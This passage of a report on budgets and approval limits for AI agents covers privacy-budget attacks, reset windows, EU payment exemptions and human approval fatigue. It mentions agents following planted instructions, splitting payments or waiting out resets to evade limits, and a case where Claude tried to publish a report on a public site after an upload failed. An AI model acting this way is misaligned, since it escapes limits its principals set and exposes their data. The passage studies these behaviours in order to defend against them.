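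- **Shared limits.** Suppose several advertisers ask a first question and follow up only if the answer is high. The follow-ups use up a limit that all advertisers share. Another advertiser whose query the system then refuses can infer that the answer was high.

In both cases, a single advertiser can learn more than its own budget allows, and the excess can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. With money, other people's spending doesn't let someone with a budget of 250 spend more than that. The proofs construct worst cases, so they show that the guarantee fails but not how much real advertisers would learn. They are still a strong reason to rely on one privacy budget across all advertisers, as Tholoniat and colleagues do, keeping the separate budgets only to share out use of the total.

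A global budget is vulnerable to starvation, in which one party uses up the budget and leaves nothing for the others. In the paper's main tests, each advertiser has a budget of 1 and all advertisers share a global budget of 8. An attacker with eight domains, each counted as a separate advertiser, could redirect a visitor through all of them in one visit, request a report from each and use up the global budget. If the visitor later bought shoes from an honest shop, the shop would get a report with no data.

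#### Tying budgets to what people do

Tholoniat and colleagues considered simpler defences. A limit on the number of requests would block honest sites, because most requests cause no privacy loss and a site can't tell in advance which ones will. A limit on how fast the budget can fall would stop a sudden attack but not a slow one. A cap on the loss from each user action, such as a click, would still let one popular site drain the budget over many clicks.

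Their design adds limits on the sites that show ads, on the sites that sell things and on how many sites one user action can bring in:

| Limit | What it covers | Size in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's budget | Reports for one advertiser | 1 |
| Global budget | All reports from the device | 8 |
| Ad site's quota | Reports that use ads shown on one site | 2 |
| Shop's quota | Reports that purchases on one site trigger | 1 |
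| Cap per user action | Different sites that can take part | 2 sites |

The limits are based on how people use the web. Somebody sees an ad on one site and later buys something on another, and each step normally involves a deliberate action. The attacker's redirects imitate dozens of these visits with a single click. With the quotas in place, emptying the global budget takes at least eight shop sites, because each site can use no more than 1 unit of it. At two sites per action, the attacker needs at least four user actions instead of one visit.

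Before it releases data, the browser deducts the loss from every budget and quota involved, or from none of them if any is too low. This also makes attacks harder, because an attacker who includes one exhausted site gets nothing. But it can hurt honest advertisers in the same way. If a user saw a shop's ads on three sites and one of those sites has no quota left, the shop loses the data from all three for that period.

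Tholoniat and colleagues tested how quotas affect honest advertisers, using real data from Criteo, an advertising company, covering about 1.4 million devices. With a quota of 2 for each ad site and no attack, the median error in advertisers' measurements was 5.2%, the same as without any quotas. With a quota of 0.5, it rose to 14.0% because the quota blocked about 16% of reports. The data covers only Criteo, so a browser that serves many advertising companies would probably need larger quotas.

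They also prove a limit on the damage. The limit grows with the number of real user actions an attacker can attract and the number of devices involved, and registering more domains doesn't raise it without those actions. It offers less protection against the owner of a popular site, and an attacker who does business with an honest site can still use up that site's quota. The draft standard has since adopted the algorithm, along with a section on the weaknesses of separate budgets.

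A company could apply the same idea to its agents by tying new budgets to something hard to fake, such as a staff request. If each request could open at most two new budgets, a runaway orchestrator would need more requests from staff before it could spend more. This would work less well for agents that run overnight on a schedule, since no staff request starts them.

### Agents that share a model

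Two agents can belong to different users, departments and chains of delegation and still fail together because they run on the same model. None of the usual budget scopes would count their actions together. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes limits for agents that serve a financial company's customers, such as those that approve refunds or raise credit limits, and extends monitoring to groups of agents that run on the same model.

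Each agent has two ceilings, a per-action approval threshold and a cumulative budget over a rolling period. An agent that exceeds its budget must stop acting alone until someone reviews it. Actions without a price, such as suspending an account, get a score on a scale the company chooses. Aldridge and Krawciw want people outside the team that builds the agent to set both ceilings, because that team has an interest in letting the agent do more.

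They would also monitor the total across all agents that use the same vendor's model or the same software to carry out actions. Suppose a bank runs five customer agents on the same model, each with a ceiling of $10,000 a day, and an update from the vendor makes them refund too much. Together, the agents could pay out $50,000 in a day without any exceeding its own ceiling. A joint ceiling of $20,000 would stop them much sooner, though it would also stop an agent that was working properly.

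Aldridge and Krawciw give formulas for the two ceilings on a single agent but not for the group, and they don't say whether passing a joint limit should halt all the agents or only alert someone. They report no test of these ceilings. The concern behind the proposal has better support, because in the AgentDojo records that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed, agents with different jobs usually did the same thing after reading the same planted instruction.

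A joint ceiling is hard to size. If the company adds up the individual ceilings, the joint one never takes effect. If it sets the joint ceiling close to what the agents spend on a normal day, an ordinary busy period will stop them all. The right figure depends on how often the agents' errors coincide, which the company may not know until the first bad update.

A shared model can also connect companies that share no ledger. Aldridge and Krawciw point to August 2007, when one or more large investment funds had to sell many of their holdings quickly. Prices fell, and other funds with similar portfolios lost heavily, although they had separate managers and no formal connection. A limit inside one fund could have capped that fund's positions, but no fund could have added up the positions of all the others.

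## Reset: when spent budget becomes available again

Suppose an agent has a budget of 250 a day that resets at midnight. It spends 250 at 11:58 p.m. and another 250 at 12:02 a.m. The agent has spent 500 in four minutes without exceeding its budget on either day.

A cap of 250 a day can mean different things, depending on how spent budget becomes available again. Most software uses a fixed window, a rolling window or a token bucket.

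### What 250 a day allows

A fixed window needs only one total, which the ledger sets to zero at midnight. This is easy to explain and takes almost no storage, but it allows the burst around midnight. A stretch of time *t* can overlap ⌈*t*/*w*⌉ + 1 windows of length *w*, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the agent can spend the full cap in each. Both four minutes and 24 hours can overlap two days, so the agent can spend up to 500 in either.

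With a rolling window, the ledger records the time and amount of every payment and stops counting each one after 24 hours, so an agent can't spend more than 250 in any 24-hour period. An agent that spends all 250 at 3 p.m. can buy nothing until 3 p.m. the next day, when the full amount becomes available again.

A token bucket refills gradually. (The tokens here are units of budget, not credentials or pieces of text.) The bucket holds at most *b* and gains *r* per unit of time. Before each payment, the ledger updates the balance:

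balance = min(*b*, old balance + *r* × time since the last update)

An agent that starts with a full bucket can spend at most *b* + *r* × *t* in time *t*. If *b* is 250 and *r* is 250 a day, it can spend 250 at once and another 250 as the bucket refills, for a total of 500 in a day. The second 250 takes a full day to spend, unlike in the burst around midnight.

| Rule | Most in four minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 30 days |
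|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, reset at midnight | 500 | 500 | 7,750 |
| Rolling window of 24 hours | 250 | 250 | 7,500 |
| Token bucket, *b* = 250, *r* = 250 a day | about 251 | 500 | 7,750 |

A bucket can also limit spending in any 24 hours to 250 if *b* and a day's refill total no more than 250. Setting both to 125 would work, but the agent could then spend only 125 a day in the long run and could never make a single purchase above 125. A rolling window has neither drawback, so it is the better choice when the daily limit has to be firm. The bucket suits an agent that must keep working after a burst of spending, because an hour after emptying it the agent has about 10 for small purchases.

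Some actions start before a reset and finish after it. Suppose an agent with a daily budget of 250 reserves all of it at 23:59, and the supplier confirms the payment at 00:01. If the ledger clears both spending and reservations at midnight, the agent gets another 250 while the first payment is still pending. The ledger should clear only the amount spent and keep the amount reserved. Refunds can also arrive after a reset. If the agent pays 100 on Monday and gets it back on Tuesday, subtracting the refund from Tuesday's total would let it spend 350 that day. The money came out of Monday's budget, which has closed, so the refund should not restore any budget.

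### Waiting as a way of splitting

Over 30 days, the choice of rule makes little difference because all three let the agent spend about 7,500 without approval.

An agent with a budget of 250 a day needs four daily allowances to move 1,000 without approval. With fixed windows, it can do this in just over 48 hours by spending 250 at the end of the first day, on each of the next two days, and at the start of the fourth. With a rolling window or a bucket, it needs 72 hours. In general, moving a total *T* with a budget of *B* per window takes *T*/*B* windows, rounded up. The same division gives the number of payments needed to get around a per-action limit and the number of spenders needed to get around separate budgets.

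Waiting also combines with using more spenders. If each of *k* spenders has a budget *B* that refills in each of *n* windows, together they can spend about

*k* × *n* × *B*

Eight sub-agents with a budget of 250 a day each can spend 60,000 in 30 days, a total the principal who set the budget may not have had in mind. That total is the number of sub-agents times the daily budget times the number of days, so lowering a per-action limit would not reduce it. Sharing one daily budget of 250 among the eight sub-agents would cut it to 7,500.

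The delay still helps because it gives people time to notice. In the simulated fleet of purchasing agents, an attacker who spread a campaign over three windows got most of it through, but nobody in the simulation checked payments between windows. If someone at a real company checks payments every Friday, a budget of 250 a day puts 1,750 at risk between checks, compared with about 22,800 if the checks are quarterly. A principal choosing a window should therefore first estimate how long a bad pattern of spending would go unnoticed, then set the daily budget from that.

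### Longer windows and budgets that never refill

A ledger can check spending against several caps at once, for example 250 a day, 1,000 a week and 3,000 a month. Over a year, the monthly cap limits the agent to 36,000, while the daily cap alone would allow 91,250.

The shorter windows also limit spending around the time the longer ones reset. With only a fixed monthly cap, an agent could spend 6,000 within minutes as one month ends and the next begins. With the weekly cap as well, spending 6,000 takes more than a month. But each extra window adds another cap that the agent can hit. An agent that spends as fast as these caps allow reaches the monthly cap on about the 18th and can't spend again until the next month. A longer window's cap can also be too high to have any effect. For example, a monthly cap of 8,000 would never stop an agent that can spend only 250 a day.

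A lifetime budget never refills, so *n* is one, and the total stays finite however long the agent waits. However, somebody has to guess how much the agent will need over its lifetime. If the guess is too high, the agent can lose the entire sum on the first day, although a daily cap would slow the loss. If the guess is too low, work stops until someone adds money. If a manager tops up the budget every month without reviewing the spending, it becomes a monthly budget.

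Whether a budget should refill depends on whether the harm it limits can be recovered from over time. A company earns money every day, so it may be able to absorb a loss of 250 on Monday and another on Tuesday. But information leaked on Monday is still exposed on Tuesday, and a second leak adds to the first. A data budget that resets every night stops counting information the recipient still has.

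### Apple's daily privacy budget

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect data from its customers' devices. Each device adds random noise to the data before sending it, so Apple doesn't receive the true data. Apple did not publish the value of ε, the measure of privacy loss, or explain how it limited the total loss. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked out both in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* by decompiling the Mac software, tracing it as it ran, and testing different settings.

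They found a ledger on each computer with a separate balance for each type of data. Every 24 hours, the software added a fixed number of records to most balances. Every 18 hours, it chose records to send and subtracted one from the matching balance for each record.

| Type of data | Loss (ε) per record | Records added per day | Permitted loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
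| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search lookups | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

A privacy loss of 1 or 2 per record is within the range researchers normally use, but a loss of 16 a day is above it. Because the balance refilled daily, the permitted total reached 480 after 30 days and kept growing. Under the definition of differential privacy, a loss of 16 means that one day's reports could be up to exp(16), or about 8.9 million, times as likely with one version of a person's data as with another, a limit so loose that it guarantees almost no privacy.

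These are upper limits on the loss, and most people probably lost less, since someone who typed no emoji, for example, sent no emoji records. Links into apps did not yet work on the Mac, so its daily limit was 6, while the iPhone software that Tang and colleagues examined allowed 14. Apple also sent the reports without names or device numbers, which should make it harder to link one person's reports, but the researchers left open how much this helps. Their figures describe software from 2016 and 2017.

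Unused balance rolled over without limit, like a token bucket with no cap on *b*. After 20 days without emoji, a user had a balance of 20. If the user then typed two emoji in each of ten languages, the software could send ten records that day and ten the next. Rollover doesn't raise the long-run total, but it allows a month's unused allowance to be spent in a short time. Under the same rule, a purchasing agent idle for 20 days could spend 5,000 in an afternoon.

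The ledger also subtracted one for every record, whether the record's loss was 1 or 2, so Apple could double the loss per record without changing the balance. In a test version of the next iPhone software, Tang and colleagues found that Apple had raised the loss for each emoji to 2, raised the limit on emoji records per language in a report from one to ten, and added new types of data. Together these changes increased the permitted daily loss by at least 29. No user could have seen this without reverse-engineering the software.

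Apple wrote the refill periods into the program, and the researchers could not speed up the refill by editing the settings or changing the computer's clock. Designers of agent budgets could copy this, because an agent that can move the ledger's clock forward can reset its own budget. The balance was less secure. Anyone with administrator rights could edit it, and twice in six months it jumped for reasons the researchers never found. They asked Apple to set sensible limits on both the daily loss and the loss over a device's lifetime.

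### Resets that wait for an event

A budget can also refill when something happens, such as the end of a task. This fits the budget to the work, so that a one-hour task and a one-month task each get a single allowance. But *n* in the formula then becomes the number of tasks, and an agent that can declare one task finished and open another can refill its budget many times a minute, whereas a time-based reset would make it wait.

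The event therefore has to be something that the agent can't bring about alone. European payment law uses proof that the payer is present.

#### Small payments under EU law

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers when banks and other payment providers must use strong customer authentication, which checks at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone), or is (such as a fingerprint).

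A provider may skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to €30, but only while the payments since the last strong authentication stay within a cumulative limit of either €100 or five payments. The rule combines a per-action threshold with a cumulative budget or quota, and each strong authentication resets the running total or count. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 or five payments cumulatively. The UK has kept the same design for online payments, with limits of £25 per payment and either £85 or five payments cumulatively, according to the FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021).

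Under the regulation, a provider may pick one limit, either the amount or the count, and apply it to every payment, according to the European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Q&A 2018_4225*. A provider that decides payment by payment must check both limits and authenticate as soon as the payer reaches either, according to the EBA's *Q&A 2018_4182*.

| What the provider checks | Payments of €2 before authentication | Payments of €30 before authentication |
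|---|---|---|
| Total only | 50, worth €100 | 3, worth €90 |
| Number only | 5, worth €10 | 5, worth €150 |
| Both | 5, worth €10 | 3, worth €90 |

With the count alone, the €30 limit on each payment keeps a thief's takings to €150.

The regulation's wording is looser than the table. It compares the limits with "previous" payments and leaves out the new one. Read literally, it would allow a fourth payment of €30, because the first three total only €90. The EBA's answer refers to the sum of all the payments, which would stop the fourth. A ledger that checks *S* ≤ *B* instead of *S* + *c* ≤ *B* therefore allows up to one extra payment per reset.

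#### What the payer's presence resets

Under this rule, a thief who steals card details and waits a year to use them can still spend at most the same €100, because the budget does not refill with time. This is an advantage over all three kinds of window when an agent might wait for its budget to reset.

This reset is a weak check because the payer can trigger it without reviewing the payments already counted. The authentication code for a payment covers only that payment's amount and recipient. Suppose an agent makes small online payments with a card that the cardholder also uses to shop online. Each time the cardholder authenticates a purchase of shoes or a train ticket, the agent can spend up to another €100, although the cardholder has confirmed nothing about the agent's payments. A cardholder who authenticates three purchases a week allows the agent to spend up to €300 a week.

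The EBA limits this a little. Under its *Q&A 2018_4226*, only an authenticated payment in person, at a shop or a cash machine, resets the contactless count, so authenticating an online payment does not. An agent's budget could follow the same principle, so that approving a software purchase would not refill the allowance for travel.

The EBA's *Q&A 2018_4429* deals with family accounts, where several people can pay from one account. Authorised users share the account holder's limit, but providers count each payment instrument separately, so three cards allow €300 in total. By the same logic, an agent that pays with its user's card would share the user's count, while an agent with its own virtual card would probably get a separate count.

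A payer can also spend more than the €100 without authentication, because three other exemptions have no cumulative limit. A provider may skip the check for recipients on a list the payer has approved, for repeat payments of the same amount to the same recipient, and for payments its fraud software rates as low-risk.

Another rule in the regulation makes a permission expire over time, whereas an ordinary budget restores one. A customer can look up an account balance online without strong authentication, but must authenticate again once 180 days have passed since last doing so. An agent's budget could combine the two mechanisms by refilling only on approval, with each approval expiring after a month.

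The limits on payments have not changed since 2018, but a replacement is on its way. The Council of the EU adopted its position on a new payment services regulation and directive on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's economic affairs committee then approved the package, and the full Parliament is provisionally scheduled to vote on 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the new rules would apply 21 months after entering into force, in late 2028 or early 2029. Providers will presumably keep using the current limits until then.

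### Spending before the reset

A budget that expires can make people spend money they would otherwise save. US federal agencies lose most of what they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the year as in an average week during the rest of the year. That is almost 9% of the year's purchases, compared with about 2% if spending were even.

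A year-end rush alone doesn't prove waste, because a careful agency might hold money back for emergencies and spend it once the danger has passed. Stronger evidence is that the information technology projects agencies bought at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings than the rest. This part of the study covers only one kind of purchase, but companies also delegate that kind to AI agents.

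The researchers favour letting agencies roll over unused money. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they think this would work only if Congress promised not to take the savings for other purposes or cut later budgets to match. Otherwise agencies would probably refuse the offer. The researchers accept that rollover would weaken Congress's control and might encourage officials to delay spending.

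In budget-aware role-based access control, a scheme from 2012 and 2013, employees used a budget to obtain permissions, and the budget expired at the end of each round. Parkinson and colleagues recount that the designers also wondered whether people would use up their budgets before the round ended so as not to lose them. But the scheme discouraged fast spending too, because people who ran through their budget quickly were more likely to face an audit.

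Parkinson and colleagues argue that giving these decisions to an AI agent removes this tactical spending. The argument is plausible for a model that has no stake in next month's allowance, but people still set the agent's tasks. A team that expects to lose its allowance on the 30th can tell its agents to use it up on the 29th, and the agents could spend it much faster than a procurement office could. Training might also produce the habit, though this is conjecture. If developers reward an agent for completed work and show it both its balance and the reset time, the agent would earn more reward by spending the remainder on marginal work than by leaving it unspent.

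Agents may be more likely to rush just after a reset. If fifty agents run out of budget in the evening and keep retrying, their whole backlog goes through shortly after midnight, and the agents that retry most often get most of the money. A token bucket reduces the rushes both before and after a reset because no large sum appears or disappears at once. It also settles the argument over rollover fairly well, since unused budget carries over, but only up to *b*. Once the bucket is full, further refill is lost, at about 10 an hour in the example of 250 a day, so some pressure to spend remains.

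### Prices that rise with repeated requests

Elastic least privilege, the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues to charge agents by the minute for permissions, uses a token bucket, which in their worked example holds up to 600 units and gains 5 a minute. The total charge over any period can't exceed the starting balance, plus the refill, plus anything the owner adds. Starting with a full bucket and no additions, the limit over 24 hours is 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 units. The 600 units are therefore the agent's allowance for a burst, and an empty bucket refills in two hours.

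A permission that uses budget more slowly than the bucket refills never empties it. In the example, reading one private code repository uses 3 units a minute, and the bucket refills at 5 units a minute. The agent has to renew the permission every hour, but the surcharge for repeated requests would raise its use only to about 3.3 units a minute, so it could keep the permission for as long as its session lasted.

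The surcharge has a reset of its own. It multiplies the price of a permission by

1 + 0.25 × Σ 2^(−*a*/30)

where the sum covers every earlier request and *a* is the age of each in minutes. A request adds 0.25 to the multiplier at first, 0.125 after half an hour and 0.0625 after an hour. For an agent that makes requests at a steady pace, the formula gives these long-run values:

| Time between requests | Price multiplier |
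|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.96 |
| 30 minutes | 1.25 |
| 1 hour | 1.08 |
| 2 hours | 1.02 |

The surcharge grows quickly for an agent that is stuck in a loop or rushing to follow a planted instruction, but it stays small for an agent that spaces out its requests. A longer half-life would make the patient agent wait longer between requests, but it would also penalize honest agents for requests they made days ago.

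The design handles approval more carefully than the EU payment rule. When the balance can't cover a request, the owner can approve a top-up. The agent can spend it only within the same task and on the permissions the owner approved, and it expires when they do. The top-up leaves the rest of the budget unchanged, whereas under the EU rule, authenticating one card payment restores the entire allowance for small payments.

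Parkinson and colleagues also have the system suggest making a permission permanent if an agent has needed it in enough of its recent tasks. If the owner agrees, the agent can use that permission without drawing on its budget. Honest agents then don't use up their budget every day on something they plainly need. But a patient attacker could use this to escape the budget, because a permission that the agent has requested harmlessly for weeks looks like one it should keep. Parkinson and colleagues warn that regular use doesn't show that permanent access is safe, and they leave the decision to the owner.

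## When the budget runs out: refusal, renewal and the return of approval

An agent that has spent its budget must stop or ask a person for more. If it asks, the principal has to approve requests again, which people do badly when requests are frequent. A budget changes how often these requests come and what each one is about.

Suppose an agent spends 6,000 a month, half of it in five payments of 600 and half in 300 payments of 10:

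| Rule | Decisions a month | Spending that a person considers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 100 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Threshold of 5 | 305 | 6,000 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 6, counting the first grant | 6,000, in blocks of 1,000 |

If an agent spends *X* in total under a budget of size *B*, a person makes about *X*/*B* decisions, however the agent divides the spending. Under a per-action threshold, the agent can reduce that number to zero by splitting its spending into small enough actions.

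The size of the budget also determines the cost of reviewing. If one review costs *r* and the budget is *B*, reviews add *r*/*B* to every unit spent. At $1 per review, the figure Srivastava and Paul used, reviews add 1% to spending under a $100 budget.

But a renewal is harder to decide on than a single payment. With a per-action threshold, the approver sees the payee and the amount before the money leaves. By the time an agent requests a renewal, it has already spent the money, and it is asking for authority to make purchases it may not have chosen yet.

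### How carefully people answer

Anthropic has published the most data on how people respond to an agent's requests. Its coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also tested whether people notice a harmful command.

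In the test, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a language model classifier decides for the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

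This is a vendor's evidence for its own product, published to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer has at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue might not explain the whole drop.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions where Claude went beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic also warned against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

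Independent research also suggests that attention fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code from AI agents approve more of it and comment less as they gain experience, while approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The paper calls this suggestive, since the change may partly reflect reviewers learning that the agents' code is good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. Experience may also shift people's attention rather than only reduce it. In usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

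All of this concerns coding, and none of it measures budget renewals. The closest comparison is another finding from Anthropic, that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but 3% of individual permission requests. Like a renewal request, a plan covers more work than a single permission request, comes less often and includes an explanation in words. But users may reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the 39% is only weak evidence that people would catch a dangerous renewal.

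### What a renewal request has to show

Suppose an agent has gone wrong, and at each renewal the person notices with probability *q*. The agent then spends *B*/*q* on average before anyone stops it. With a budget of 250:

| Chance of noticing at each renewal | Average spending before a refusal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
| 13.6% | about 1,840 |
| 5% | 5,000 |

The two lower rates come from Anthropic's test of coding commands, so they only illustrate how much attention matters. Halving *B* also doubles the number of renewals, and if people then notice problems half as often, the average loss under the formula stays the same.

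A person can notice a problem only if the request contains evidence of it. In *Budgets*, a tutorial on Anthropic's hosted agents, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent a cap of ten cents. After about 14 seconds of work, the agent had spent 12 cents. The log showed eleven tool calls, but the agent had not yet written a message. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent finished its report at $1.83. Avilla had set the first cap low to demonstrate the pause, but a manager who approved the same increase from the same log would be granting fifty times the original budget knowing only that the agent had searched the web.

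Technical detail in a request can also hide its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let the agent proceed without prompts, and in 31 the prompt told them too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

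A renewal request should therefore show:

- what the spent budget bought, by payee, with the largest items first
- how much of the task is complete, according to records that the agent can't edit
- how much more the agent wants, and for what
- the total so far, including every earlier renewal
- which of the actions the principal can still undo
- what will happen to the unfinished work if the answer is no

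The total matters because agents tend to ask for too little. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working without a budget limit, then returned to each step, told the model what it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need or whether the task was impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and running a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still predicted success more than 70% of the time.

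An agent that underestimates the cost of a task will keep coming back for small additional amounts. Each request looks small beside the money already spent, so a person may approve over five requests a total they would have refused if asked for it all at once. This has the same effect as splitting a large payment into smaller ones to stay under an approval threshold, and it can happen without any bad intent.

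A simple check is to extrapolate from spending so far. If an agent has spent *C* on *k* of *T* equal steps, it will need about *C* × *T*/*k* − *C* more. An agent that has spent 200 to process 8 of 20 invoices should need about 300. In the warehouse task, this kind of estimate often did as well as the models at predicting cost.

A model's judgment that a task is impossible deserves more trust than its budget requests. Lin and colleagues stopped runs that the model declared impossible, which saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the success rate by at most 4.2 percentage points. Several of these models now have newer versions, but skill at the task and skill at estimating were only weakly correlated (about 0.35), so better agents won't necessarily make better requests.

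### Routine top-ups

If nobody reviews renewals, a budget effectively refills itself, and software can grant renewals faster than a manager can. Avilla describes a notification that lets a supervising program decide whether to raise a paused agent's cap. If the program always raises it, the agent effectively has no cap. Docker, whose software runs agents with a cost limit per session, similarly says that a limit users could spend again on every message "would not be a ceiling at all".

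One remedy, so far only a design suggestion, is to limit the number of renewals as well. If a team leader can renew a budget of 250 three times, the agent can spend at most 1,000 before the request goes to somebody else, such as someone in the finance department. The new approver hasn't already agreed to three renewals and isn't trying to finish the project.

### Approving one payment without raising the limit

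When an agent needs to make a payment that its budget won't cover, the principal can approve that payment without changing the budget. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed design for this in *Provable Authority* but do not test it. They are executives at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software.

Their example uses the procurement agent from the companion paper *Provable Compliance*, with its limits of $5,000 a payment and $25,000 a month, and lets it pay only approved suppliers. The agent proposes a payment of $50,000 to a new supplier, which then goes through these steps:

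1. The system calculates a digest, a short code derived from the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, fees and other details. Changing any of them produces a different code.
2. It provisionally reserves the money.
3. The finance director and a second approver see the details and approve that digest. Each must already have authority to approve such a payment.
4. The system checks everything again and issues a credential that works once, for that payment only.
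5. The payment software recalculates the digest from the actual instruction before sending it.

If someone changes the supplier's bank account after the first approval, the digest no longer matches and both people must approve again.

The agent's limits are still $5,000 and $25,000 when it makes its next proposal. If the director had raised them to allow the payment, the agent could have spent the extra money on other purchases, and could have kept doing so in later months.

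The ledger should record approved payments in a separate total. If an approved $50,000 purchase counted toward the $25,000 monthly budget, it would halt routine work until the next month. If it were left out of every total, later reviewers would underestimate the agent's spending.

This approach suits occasional large payments. But an agent that runs out of budget with 200 small payments left would need 200 approvals, and a budget is supposed to prevent such frequent prompts. A limited top-up, like the one Parkinson and colleagues propose, works better in that case.

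### Running out halfway

A refusal can do damage when it interrupts a task partway through. An agent that runs out of budget after paying for a flight leaves the user with no hotel. One that runs out after moving half of a company's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable. Cloud providers' spending caps can have similar effects when they shut down running services.

The cleanest way to avoid running out of budget partway through a sequence is to reserve its whole cost before the first step. If an agent needs to reserve 400 for a flight and 300 for a hotel but has only 600 left, it buys neither. This requires somebody to know the steps and their maximum prices in advance.

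The principal can hold back part of the budget for winding down. With a budget of 1,000 and a reserve of 100, the agent can start new purchases until it has used 900. After that it can only cancel bookings, save its work and report what it has left unfinished. The reserve should cover the most expensive cleanup the agent could face. The ledger, rather than the agent, should classify which actions count as winding down, because the agent could otherwise spend the reserve on a purchase by calling it a cancellation.

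Chen and colleagues tested the recovery reserve in their defence against token-wasting attacks, setting it at 10% of each run's budget with at most three attempts. Before resuming, the system checked which actions had already taken effect, so that it wouldn't repeat a refund, for example. The results below are for a Qwen model on customer-service tasks:

| Attack | Tasks completed with the reserve | Tasks completed without it | Share of the reserve used |
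|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that the agent keeps rereading | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| Oversized tool results | 64% | 23% | 19% |
| False error messages | 55% | 31% | 32% |

A tenth of the budget therefore achieved a lot, and the system used less than half of it. The budget also reduced task completion. Under the heaviest planted-text attack, the agent with the full defence completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% for one without it, though it used 22.5% fewer tokens.

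When the agent can wait, pausing is simpler. According to Avilla, Anthropic's hosted agents keep their files and conversation when they reach a session's cap, and continue from the same point if somebody raises the cap. But circumstances can change during the pause. For example, a hotel may release a provisional booking while the agent waits for its manager.

An agent can also continue with cheaper work. It might switch to a cheaper model or, if its payment budget is spent, prepare orders for a person to place. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, the agent can't make payments above its limits, but it may prepare proposals for them and send those to a person.

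The refusal should tell the agent which of these options it has. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents by design look for another way when a user denies permission, which can be worse. Anthropic describes a case in which the upload of a report to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's classifier blocked the attempt. Claude Code also has a quota on refusals, and returns to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

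### Showing agents what they have left

If agents could see their remaining budget, they might plan around it and run out less often. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. After each tool call, one group of agents saw how many calls they had used and how many remained. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the cap applying separately to searches and page visits:

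| Agent | Cap on each tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the balance | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Can't see the balance | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Sees the balance | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

An agent that could see its balance did about as well with a cap of 10 as an uninformed agent did with a cap of 100, at 31% lower cost. But when both had the same cap, the informed agent spent 31% more. It also received advice on how to search at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of what remained, so the figures don't isolate the effect of seeing the balance.

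Agents that couldn't see their balance stopped early, often because they thought their answer was good enough, so a larger cap made little difference to them. Agents that could see it kept improving as the cap rose because they used more of the budget. A visible balance therefore seems to help agents use a budget better rather than use less of it. A principal who shows an agent a generous cap as a precaution should expect it to use more.

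Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token countdown that Claude sees as it works, so that it can finish with a summary instead of stopping mid-action. If the budget is clearly too small for the task, Claude may refuse to start, do a much smaller job or stop early. The countdown is advisory, so Claude may exceed it when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing.

A principal can therefore give the agent a target of 900 and have the ledger enforce a cap of 1,000 that the agent can't change. The remaining 100 is the reserve for winding down.

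### How large the budget should be

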